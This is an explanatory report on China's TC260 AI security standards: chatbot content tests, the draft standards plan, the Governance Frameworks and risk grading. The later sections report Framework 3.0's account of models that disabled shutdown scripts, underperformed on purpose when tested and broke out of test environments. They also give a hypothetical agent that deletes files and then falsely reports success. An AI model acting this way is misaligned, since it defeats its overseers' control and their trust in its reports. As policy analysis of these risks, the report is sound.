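# China's AI security standards beyond chatbots: TC260's plans for agents, code, computing platforms and incidents

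## How TC260 makes standards and what it requires of chatbots

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts China's national cybersecurity standards, which set out what a product or service must do to count as secure. Most of its several hundred standards concern older subjects such as cryptography, identity checks and cloud computing. Its first detailed AI rules cover generative AI services for the public, mostly chatbots. Companies work through these rules when they register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In January 2025 the committee published a draft plan for standards covering much of the rest of AI, including agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and accounts), generated code, computing platforms and security incidents.

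The chatbot rules are the baseline for that later work. Most of what TC260 publishes is formally voluntary, so the rules' influence depends on how China makes and uses standards. The Chinese term for security, *anquan*, also covers safety, so a TC260 security standard may deal with hackers, defamation or a chatbot's account of Chinese history.

### The committee

TC260 is a committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state agency in charge of national standards, but it also answers to the CAC. Stratford and Luo, writing around the end of 2016, described it as jointly supervised by the two. Its personnel show the CAC's influence. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to the *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) from the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), an EU-funded project that follows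 Chinese standard-setting. A CAC vice minister, Wang Xiujun, also presided over the first meeting of an earlier line-up of the committee, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*.

TC260's central position dates to August 2016 and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization* (2016). Mondaq's *China releases guidelines to strengthen cybersecurity standardisation* summarizes the policy as making TC260 solely responsible for reviewing, approving and releasing national cybersecurity standards, which is slightly too strong. The title pages of TC260's national standards list the SAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) as the issuers, and other ministries have kept some standards for themselves. *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws* (Xi and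 Liu, 2026) gives the example of the mandatory standard for dedicated network security products, which belongs to the Ministry of Public Security.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs TC260's secretariat, and working groups discuss the drafts. AI security got its own working group, WG9, only in the spring of 2026. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes its first meeting, in Zhuhai. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Its 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Foreign firms can join only through such subsidiaries, because applicants had to have legal personality and be registered in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the call for members, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation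 on membership* (2026).

Companies help write the standards that will bind them. About forty organisations drafted the national standard for chatbots. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### From proposal to entry into force

The rules for making any national standard are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the Measures for the Administration of National Standards. The steps are:

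1. proposal of a project
2. approval of the project
3. drafting
4. public consultation
5. technical review
6. notification abroad
7. numbering
8. approval and publication

A project that clears the second step receives a plan number. One data-security draft on the spring 2026 agenda had the number 20260948-T-469, where the first four digits give the year and the T marks a recommended standard. The new proposals on the same agenda had no number yet. WG9's first meeting covered work at several stages: eight proposals, five standards already under development, and two translations of standards into foreign languages.

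The government wants to speed up this process. The national outline for standardisation, *国家标准化发展纲要*, set a target that by 2025 national standards would take 18 months or less to make, on average.

The chatbot rules went through consultation twice, first as a technical document and then as a national standard. TC260 opened a two-week consultation on the technical document on 11 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 basic requirements for security of generative artificial intelligence services* (2023), and released the final text, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. Less than three months later, it published a draft national standard on the same subject. The comment period ended on 22 July 2024, according to Geopolitechs's *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). SAMR and the SAC issued the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025. The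 text went online on 30 June and took effect on 1 November. TC260 issues documents that are not national standards in large part because they are faster to produce. The technical document took under five months from first public draft to release, while the national standard took about eleven months to be issued and another six to take effect.

Mandatory standards follow the same steps, but ministries do more of the work and the requirements are stricter. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2020 measures on mandatory national standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*), the responsible ministry proposes the project, organises the drafting, collects comments and runs the technical review. The standards authority approves the project and assigns the number. The State Council, or a body it has authorised, gives final approval. A mandatory standard can be issued only if a named department will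 enforce it and a law or regulation allows that department to act against violators.

A regulation can change while TC260 is still drafting the standard that supports it. In December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, meaning chatbots that present themselves as human-like companions, and TC260 planned a mandatory standard to go with them. The CAC issued the final measures in April 2026. According to SESEC, the drafters then had to revise the standard heavily to match, and WG9's leaders expected approval for publication in April 2027, a year after the final measures were issued.

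### Kinds of document and their legal force

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), China's Standardization Law, requires organisations to carry out mandatory standards and encourages them to adopt recommended ones. TC260 produces both kinds, as well as documents that are not "standards" in the law's sense.

- A mandatory national standard has a number beginning with GB. Since 2020 all of its technical requirements must bind, and each must be something an inspector can verify. (Before that, as Xi and Liu explain, a standard could be mandatory in some clauses and voluntary in others.) TC260 has very few of these. One covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Another, which appears in SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), covers wiping data from electronic products.
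- A recommended national standard has a number beginning with GB/T. Most of TC260's standards are of this kind, including the one for chatbots.
- A technical document comes out in TC260's own name. It is not a national standard, but TC260 may turn it into one later, as it did with TC260-003.
- A practice guideline is a short document from the secretariat on how to do some particular thing. It binds nobody by itself.
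- A research or technical report surveys a subject and has no legal force. The secretariat released five in spring 2026, on AI agents, smart driving, industrial robots with AI, 6G and satellite networks.

When the AI plan came out in early 2025, TC260 had published 12 recommended standards, one technical document and three practice guidelines on AI security, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). The committee had no mandatory standard on AI yet, though one was in preparation.

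Read literally, the law allowed companies to ignore everything TC260 had published on AI, but the way regulators use these documents kept companies from doing so.

In the textbook account, a voluntary standard becomes binding when a law refers to it, because the duty to obey the law then extends to the standard. Xi and Liu show that this rarely happens. They found 1,488 Chinese standards on network and information security, counting national, industry, local and association standards. The Cybersecurity Law refers only to the mandatory requirements of national standards, and just five of the 1,488, about 0.3%, were mandatory national standards. In some areas the law refers to mandatory standards that nobody has written, so the provision has no content. If citation in law were the only way for standards to become binding, recommended standards on AI would hardly matter.

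TC260's standards affect chatbots mainly through registration. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services are binding and require a security assessment, but they leave open what a good assessment looks like. SESEC describes TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as setting a clear standard for it. Under TC260-003, a provider assesses its service against every clause, or hires a third party to do so, and marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the provider does the assessment in-house, the people responsible for the company, for the security assessment and for the assessment's legal part all sign the report. The provider submits the report with its registration papers. If the service fails a clause, the provider may show that another measure achieves the same effect, or submit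 a plan for meeting the requirement later.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, confirmed in a 2024 talk that providers' self-assessments largely followed this document (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). GB/T 45654 also supports registration, testing and evaluation, according to its introduction.

The same thing is happening with consumer hardware, where even a practice guideline can become a test. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026) set up a cybersecurity label for internet-connected products. Manufacturers join voluntarily, but regulators decide which national standard or technical document applies to each type of product. Home cameras are the first products covered, and the basis for testing them is a practice guideline that the secretariat drafted in March 2026. A proposal to turn the guideline into a national standard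 followed within weeks. CESI, which runs the secretariat, also keeps the register of labels.

A regulator who uses a recommended standard as a yardstick can apply some parts strictly and overlook others, so not every clause necessarily has the force of law in practice. The editors at CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the chatbot standard, doubt that the authorities can enforce its more stringent measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

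### What the chatbot rules require

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is the final text, numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It applies to anyone who offers the public generated text, images, audio or video, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. It has chapters on training data, the model and the surrounding service, followed by a long appendix of test methods.

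The first requirements cover training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, the provider must sample it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must sample again after collecting, and the same 5% limit applies before the data can be used for training. Data that passes must still be filtered with keywords, classification models or human spot checks. The provider also needs licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for scraped data, and consent for personal information. It may use foreign data but must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, for which the standard gives no figure.

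Everything in these checks turns on a list of 31 content risks:

- Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values. They range from inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image to promoting terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets.
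- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher stakes, like medical information or psychological counselling.

For training data, "illegal and unhealthy" mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups. The list mixes political censorship with concerns that regulators elsewhere would recognise. The test methods do not separate the two, so a model that defames a private person fails an item in the same way as one that insults the state.

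To test a model, the provider builds banks of questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000, covering every language and type of content the service offers. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. Those minimums add up to only 1,130, so providers have considerable freedom over the other 870. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions. One contains questions it should decline, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Providers must refresh all three banks at least monthly. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which they update weekly.

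The appendix then sets sample sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
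| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

"Acceptable" means free of all the listed risks. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, and the 90% pass mark allows up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 to contain prohibited content. The provider must also screen what users type and suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. The public should therefore see fewer bad answers than the pass mark allows, though the standard sets no pass mark for the filtered service.

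The last row of the table balances the one before it by limiting how often a model can refuse. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions from a bank that deliberately includes sensitive subjects, and its answers in the main test must still avoid the 31 risks. Without this limit, the easiest way for a company to pass would be to train a model that declines anything near politics.

Most of these numbers are in an appendix labeled "for reference". Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text. The distinction has little formal meaning in a recommended standard, but it could give an assessor some leeway on sample sizes that they would not have on the 90% mark.

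The chapter on the service contains more familiar consumer protections. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on what they type, and the option should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Providers need a complaints channel with time limits, and either protections for minors or a way to keep them out. When a model runs on a phone or other device, the provider cannot watch the conversation, so the device needs its own keyword filter and security log, and must receive updates when it connects to the network.

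### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The pass marks are the same in both texts, so a company that had passed under TC260-003 did not need higher scores. The final text is much more explicit about how to check each clause, specifying which records to pull, how many, and what result counts as compliance. It is also stricter in places. For example, the manual check of 4,000 training items used to cover the whole training set but now applies to each type of data separately. Under a new clause, providers are also to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger.

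The national standard, GB/T 45654, also omits a warning in TC260's 2024 document, which told providers to pay attention to long-term risks from AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, or that people might use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Ng noticed at the time that the warning came with no concrete tests and that the May 2024 draft of the national standard had already dropped it. Ng thought the subject might return, since TC260 had discussed such risks at length in a separate governance framework that year.

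The final standard also omits the 2024 rule that anyone building on another company's foundation model must choose a registered one. It omits the hardware clauses too, which had required providers to assess the supply chain of their chips, software and computing power, and recommended chips that can verify their own start-up process.

The user rules became looser in one respect. In 2024, if a user entered three prohibited inputs in a row, or five in a day, the provider had to take measures such as suspending service. Now each provider sets its own threshold and announces it.

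### The companion standards

GB/T 45654 refers readers to two other recommended standards for detail, both of which the authorities finalised in April 2025. GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. Its public draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), requires every data sample to carry a record of its origin, such as a web address, a dataset name or a user's identification number. Text generated by another AI must also carry the version of the model that produced it. The draft also requires access controls, encryption, monitoring and an emergency plan for the data. GB/T 45674 covers annotation, which means labelling the examples from which a model learns. GB/T 45654 already contains the core requirements for annotation: annotators need training and a test before they start, nobody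 may review their own work on the same task, and a reviewer must approve every item that teaches the model about safety.

Labelling of AI-generated content has moved furthest from guidance to binding requirements. It began with a practice guideline in 2023 and has had a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, since 2025. On labelling, GB/T 45654, a recommended standard, simply refers to the national rules, which include the mandatory standard.

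### What the tests measure

GB/T 45654 covers system security as well as content. Providers must monitor for injection attacks, in which someone slips hostile instructions into the model's input. They must also audit their development frameworks for vulnerabilities, keep training systems separate from the systems that serve users, and back up data, models and tools. Several of TC260's later AI projects start from clauses like these. Assessors check the security requirements differently from the content requirements. For injection attacks, they review whether the provider has a monitoring system, a detection method and logs. For backdoors, they look for a technical plan and inspection records. They do not attack the system repeatedly and measure how often it resists. The numerical tests apply only to training data and the model's answers.

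This approach suits a chatbot, which does harm mainly through what it says, but it suits an agent much less well. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's email deletes the wrong folder and then reports that the job is done. The report contains none of the 31 risks, and tests using the question banks could not detect the deletion. The standard has no clauses on which tools a system may call, whose permissions it uses, or when a person must approve an action.

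The standard also has few requirements for computing infrastructure, now that the 2024 clauses on chips and supply chains are gone. The remaining ones cover separating training from live service, auditing software and keeping backups. A provider must also have "emergency management measures" for its model and deal promptly with problems found through monitoring. The standard does not grade incidents by severity, set a deadline for reporting them, or name an authority to notify.

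## The 2025 draft standards system and how it turns risks into standards

TC260's plan for AI beyond chatbots is a draft called 《人工智能安全标准体系（V1.0）》, or *AI Security Standards System (V1.0)*, which was open for public comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. It maps the standards that TC260 had already published or begun, along with subjects for future ones, but contains no requirements itself. Each new standard still has to go through the ordinary procedure, from proposal to publication.

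The Standards System supports two other documents, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). One is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding list of AI risks and countermeasures. TC260 released the first edition, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024. The other is the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, the binding regulation behind chatbot registration.

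The Framework covers far more than the Interim Measures do, from biased training data to AI that people can no longer control. Regulators already have a use for a standard that spells out an article of the Interim Measures, but many of the Framework's other subjects had no comparable regulation when TC260 drew up the plan.

### The five parts

TC260 rearranged the plan shortly before publishing it. The version that SESEC saw in December 2024 had 43 ongoing and planned projects in five groups. The January draft also has five parts, but they are not quite the same ones. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists them, and the December version gives an idea of what belongs in each:

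- Foundational standards supply what the others build on. In December these included terminology, methods of classification and grading, and basic requirements.
- Security management standards deal with how an organisation governs its AI. The December examples were development, operation and supply chains.
- Key technology standards protect particular kinds of AI, such as content generators and agents.
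- Testing and evaluation standards are for checking AI systems and the protections around them.
- Product and application standards cover the use of AI in different industries.

The testing group is new. In December, TC260 instead had a group called "foundational support", which covered the security of data and systems. The change may reflect members' proposals at the time. At a TC260 meeting that month, there was strong support for projects on test data for generative AI, security testing of AI applications, and detection of AI-generated content.

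The parts overlap, and none is devoted to a single kind of AI. A method for grading agents by risk would belong under foundational standards, protection of their tools and accounts under key technologies, and a standard for agents in banks under applications. A company that builds agents therefore has to search the whole plan for standards that might apply to it.

Work on applications has since spread across ministries. In January 2026, TC260's secretariat published a draft guideline with general rules for securing AI applications. Its drafters included two state banks and the information centres of the health, education and emergency management authorities. Six sector documents followed, covering broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. WG9, TC260's working group on AI, voted in July 2026 on moving them to public consultation, according to a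 blogger's report on the news portal Sina, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026).

### Following a risk through the plan

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Framework 1.0 divides risks into two categories. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and the three types are risks from models and algorithms, from data, and from AI systems. Application risks come from how people use the technology, and the four types concern cyberspace, the physical world, cognition (what people see and believe) and ethics. SESEC explains that Annex I of the Standards System links these seven types to standards.

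TC260 has turned the risks of training data, for example, into detailed requirements. Data is one of the three types of inherent risk in the Framework. The main dangers are that the data contains harmful material, that its source is unknown, or that annotators labelled it badly. Two of the chatbot standards, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on annotation, address these dangers.

Each standard also has a legal basis in the Interim Measures. SESEC's December report matches the data standard to Article 7, which requires lawful sources and better data quality, and the annotation standard to Article 8, which requires clear and workable annotation rules. The Framework identifies the risk, the regulation creates the legal duty, and the standard sets out what a provider should do.

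Some requirements for providers are very specific. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final annotation standard requires fine-tuning on at least 200 examples for each of the 31 content risks. An earlier draft also required 30% of all annotations to be about security, but the final text lowered that share to 3%, a large concession to developers. The final data standard added checks for false statements in synthetic training data (data generated by another AI).

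Framework 1.0 lists the possibility that AI will become uncontrollable in the future. To address this risk, the Standards System proposes an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Guardrails are controls around a model that block or limit unsafe behaviour. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide, and TC260 does not seem to have issued it since. The Interim Measures did not require the guide, and no registration depended on it.

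The link between a risk and a standard is therefore not much evidence of how well the standard deals with the risk. The plan has entries for both training data and loss of control, but the first leads to sample sizes and pass marks, while the second leads only to the title of a guide.

### What TC260 had finished and what it had begun

When the consultation opened, the committee had published 16 documents on AI security and was working on eight more, by SESEC's count:

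| Kind of document | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | 0 | 1 |
| Recommended national standard | 12 | 6 |
| Technical document | 1 | 0 |
| Practice guideline | 3 | 1 |

The total of 24 matches Concordia AI's count for the draft. The December version had 43 projects, and the difference is probably mostly due to how TC260 counted work it had not started. Concordia AI also found plans in the draft for new standards on loss of control, alignment (making a model follow human intentions and values), testing benchmarks, risk assessment, agents, and models that handle several types of content. These seem to be in addition to the 24.

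Two-thirds of the 24 documents were complete only four months after the Framework came out. National standards take longer than that to make, so TC260 must have started most of the published ones before the Framework existed. The plan largely sorted existing work under a new list of risks.

The unfinished work was also mostly about generated content. The mandatory standard covered the labelling of AI-generated material. The six recommended standards almost certainly included the three for chatbots, which were still drafts in January and became final in April. Together, these account for at least four of the eight unfinished items.

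The next table covers the subjects furthest from chatbots. The earlier status of code, computing platforms and components comes from SESEC's December report, and that of agents comes from Concordia AI's account of the January draft.

| Area | Title or subject | Around January 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Agent safety (no title yet) | Planned | Practice guideline on deploying and using agents issued; mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, still in preparation in July 2026 |
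| Generated code | *Security Requirements for AI Code Generation Services* | In draft | No final standard known |
| Computing platforms | *Security Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms* | In public consultation | Final standard, GB/T 45958-2025 |
| Components | Supply chain security of large models | Proposal | No final standard known |
| Incidents | Practice guideline on AI emergency response | Possibly the one guideline in progress | Issued on 22 September 2025 |

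The status of the code standard was somewhat unclear even then. SESEC describes it both as a draft and as one of the proposals likely to become formal projects, so drafting had probably begun before formal approval.

The guideline on agents came out on 1 July and covers their use from initial assessment to decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The incident guideline adapts China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents to AI services, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260 produced both guidelines before it had a finished national standard in either area.

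The computing platform standard is a partial exception to the idea that standards need a regulation behind them. It was already in public consultation in December 2024 and became final in 2025, although it is not among the standards SESEC matched to the Interim Measures. The exception is only partial because the standard is a voluntary framework.

### A draft that stayed a draft

TC260 does not appear to have finalised V1.0 or formally replaced it. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* ends on 21 February 2025, with the committee processing the comments, and has no entry for adoption, withdrawal or a second version. The tracker could have missed a quiet release on a Chinese website, but later accounts of the committee's work do not mention a final version either.

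The committee seems to treat the system as a continuing programme of work that does not depend on a final text of V1.0. In May 2026, WG9 held a two-day meeting in Shanghai, where more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Sina reports that at the July meeting, members reviewed progress on the "AI security standards system" and decided what to work on next.

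The plan is not binding, so its unfinished state has no direct legal effect, but it does make the work harder for outsiders to follow. Once a standard has a project number, a company can look up its status. It is much harder to find out whether TC260 has dropped or only postponed a planned subject, such as the guardrails guide.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also has a plan for AI security standards. It set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, and the committee published a draft guide on 27 March 2025. The guide includes the security of infrastructure, data, models and applications, so it overlaps heavily with TC260's plan. Concordia AI notes that MIIT's committee concentrates on industry standards, which rank below national ones, but that it planned to finish them in two to three years.

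### How the list of risks changed

TC260 has revised the Framework every September, during China's national cybersecurity week, so the risks the Standards System is supposed to address have changed twice since the consultation.

Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. It added a third category, derivative risks, for the wider effects of large-scale AI use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives job losses, energy demand and harm to education as examples. TC260 also introduced five levels of risk and reorganised its advice around the stages of an AI system's life cycle. Jiang's China Daily article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), describes this as a move from a static list of risks to governance of the full life cycle.

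The second edition also covers severe risks in much more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The edition also covers the danger that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles.

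To address loss of control, Framework 2.0 recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and suggests emergency mechanisms to halt a system in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes, and thought it brought existential risks from AI into Chinese policy.

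TC260 released the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the drafters. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) attributes the update, in its preface, to AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

The new list keeps the three categories of Framework 2.0 but differs considerably from the seven types in Annex I. There are now four inherent types, because models and algorithms have become separate entries. The old type for AI systems has given way to one for computing facilities and the environment in which AI runs. It includes three risks:

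- Flaws or backdoors in chips and scheduling platforms could let an attacker steal a model, alter it or hijack its training.
- Frameworks, software libraries and protocols could contain vulnerabilities, as could the plugins and skills that agents use.
- Foreign governments could cut off supplies of chips, software and services.

The third item obviously refers to American export controls, though the text names no country. Security standards can make Chinese alternatives safer to use but cannot restore access to foreign chips.

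Agents come first among the application risks. An agent may have too many permissions or lose its credentials to an attacker. It may misunderstand a task or pursue the wrong goal. Someone may tamper with the tools it calls, and its memory may leak or contain false information. The agent appendix takes up about nine pages, more than the chapter on technical countermeasures for all the other risks. Robots and other AI with a physical body have their own entry, as do AI-assisted cyberattacks.

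Framework 1.0 treated loss of control as a possible future risk. Framework 3.0 still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it also treats unexpected behaviour as an inherent risk of present models. Drawing on industry reports, it describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that self-improving AI might develop beyond what people can foresee or control.

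These risks are hard to fit into the January 2025 annex. An agent with excessive permissions could fall under systems, cyberspace or the physical world, depending on what it does. A model that disables its shutdown script could fall under models or ethics. TC260 could solve this by publishing a new annex, but it would have to decide which standard covers each new risk, and several of the risks have no standard yet.

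### Severe risks without matching requirements

Critics have pointed out since Framework 1.0 that TC260 names severe risks but gives developers little guidance on addressing them. Concordia AI found that the framework mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI, but that few of its technical measures dealt with them. TC260 then left the one warning about such risks out of the national chatbot standard. The September 2025 incident guideline lists AI sharing hacking techniques as an example of an incident, but does not cover loss of control.

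Framework 2.0 went further and recommends keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data, to limit what models know about weapons. Sheehan and Singer were less impressed by its answer to the misuse of open models, which is only to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others. Neither recommendation is a standard with a test that a model can fail.

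TC260 could fairly easily add weapons to its existing tests. GB/T 45654 already has a refusal test, and TC260 could write a similar one for questions about pathogens or nerve agents, perhaps with a pass mark above 95%, since one good answer may be enough to do harm. Because the method already exists, TC260 seems to have left weapons out because it had other priorities.

Tests for loss of control are much harder to write, because question banks cannot measure how a system behaves over a long task with real tools. Framework 3.0 describes models that behave differently when they notice a test, so a good result might be weak evidence of safety. Sheehan and Singer observe that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere, including China. A pass mark for something nobody knows how to measure properly could do more harm than good if companies treated it as proof of safety.

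It is also somewhat unclear how urgent Chinese institutions consider the problem. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of very capable AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer also expect control of political content to remain the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

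Others see the Framework as an early sign of future standards. Soon after the first edition, Ng suggested that it could indicate how standards bodies were thinking about severe risks, but left open whether those risks would reach final standards. Sheehan and Singer go further and expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, citing the labelling standards, which took effect within a year of Framework 1.0.

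Labelling is weak evidence for this, however, because the CAC's labelling rules would very likely have appeared without the Framework. TC260 published its first labelling guideline a year before Framework 1.0, and the CAC published its draft rules on 14 September 2024, only five days after the Framework.

Grading is a better example, because Framework 2.0 introduced a method for grading AI risks and TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on it ten days later. Incidents are another example. Framework 1.0 called for tracking AI safety incidents and sharing information about them, and the emergency guideline followed a year later. Agents were a planned subject in January 2025, and a mandatory standard on them was in preparation by mid-2026. These cases suggest that the Framework and the plan are a useful guide to which subjects TC260 will take up, but a poorer guide to how soon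 it will do so or how strict it will be.

The Framework may also partly replace binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC was in no hurry to make new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and kept its influence through yearly updates of the Framework. If so, adding a risk to the list can influence companies even if no standard follows, because they learn what worries the regulator. The CAC has since made binding rules, including those of April 2026 on human-like companions, but they deal with a product already on the market.

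Severe risks seem most likely to enter the standards in the same way, through products that companies already sell. An agent that exceeds its permissions or resists being stopped is an everyday security problem for the business that runs it, and also a small-scale version of the loss of control that the Framework describes. TC260 can write rules on permissions, logs and shutdown for such agents without first settling how likely the worst outcomes are. Those rules would not cover a model that helps someone make a weapon, since it can do this just by answering questions.

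## Grading AI applications by risk and guiding the organisations that deploy them

The chatbot standard, GB/T 45654, covers companies that offer generated content to the public. It doesn't cover a hospital that uses AI to triage patients, a bank that uses it to assess loans, or a factory that uses it to steer a robot arm. These organisations use AI in their own operations, often with a model that another company trained, and the AI making a bad decision is usually a bigger danger there than it producing prohibited text.

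Organisations that deploy AI can still come under the chatbot rules if they build a service for the public. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security warned that registering a base model does not cover the services other organisations build on it, as Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports. A hospital that puts a symptom chatbot on its website therefore counts as a provider and needs its own registration and security assessment.

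TC260 is working on a different method for AI used inside an organisation, in which the organisation grades each application by the harm it could cause. Riskier applications need stronger safeguards and more capable operators. In December 2026, most of this was still in draft.

### Three criteria and five levels

The grading method dates from Framework 2.0, and TC260 kept its criteria in Framework 3.0. According to SESEC, the three criteria are the setting in which people use the application, its level of intelligence, and its scale. The setting matters because the same error does more harm in an operating theatre than in an office. A more intelligent system can do more on its own, which leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a larger scale increases the harm an error can do. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

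A planned national standard would turn the criteria into a procedure. TC260's secretariat issued the draft for comment on 15 July 2026, according to Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Developers and operators would do the grading themselves. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes how it works:

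1. Identify the types of risk from the setting, the task and the system's intelligence. The task may be to generate content, support a decision or control something autonomously. An appendix lists risks to look for, from cyberattacks and physical harm to effects on what people believe.
2. Estimate how likely each risk is and how severe the result would be.
3. Give the application the strictest level that applies.

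The draft uses the task as a criterion where the Framework uses scale. Scale presumably still matters in the second step, since an error that reaches more people does more damage.

In the third step, an application's grade is set by its most serious risk, so an application with twenty trivial risks and one major risk is graded as major-risk. The company can lower the grade only by dealing with the worst risk. China Briefing advises companies to design for a target grade from the start, because changing a live application costs far more.

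It is unclear when the standard will be ready. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both say the consultation ends on 13 September 2027. China Briefing takes the 14-month period as a sign that the committee expects a lot of comments. But the year may well be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, the usual consultation period for a Chinese national standard. If the consultation ended then, TC260 has had the comments since September 2026. If the 2027 date is right, a final standard is unlikely before 2028.

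### An office search tool and a hospital triage system

Suppose a company with 300 employees installs a tool that answers questions using its internal documents. The tool should get a low risk grade because it is used in an ordinary office, acts only when asked, and has few users. Its most likely failure is a wrong answer about travel expenses, which a colleague will correct.

The grade also depends on which documents the tool can search. If they include salary files and the tool doesn't check who has permission to read them, any employee can find out a colleague's salary by asking. That risk alone could raise the whole tool's grade to moderate or considerable. The company can lower the grade again by making the tool enforce existing permissions. If the company later lets the tool send emails or edit files, it has to grade the tool again, because the tool can then take actions as well as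 answer questions.

Suppose a hospital uses software that ranks patients by urgency based on their symptoms and vital signs. A wrong ranking can kill someone, so the severity is high under any reading of the criteria. "Major" seems a reasonable grade, but careful assessors could disagree.

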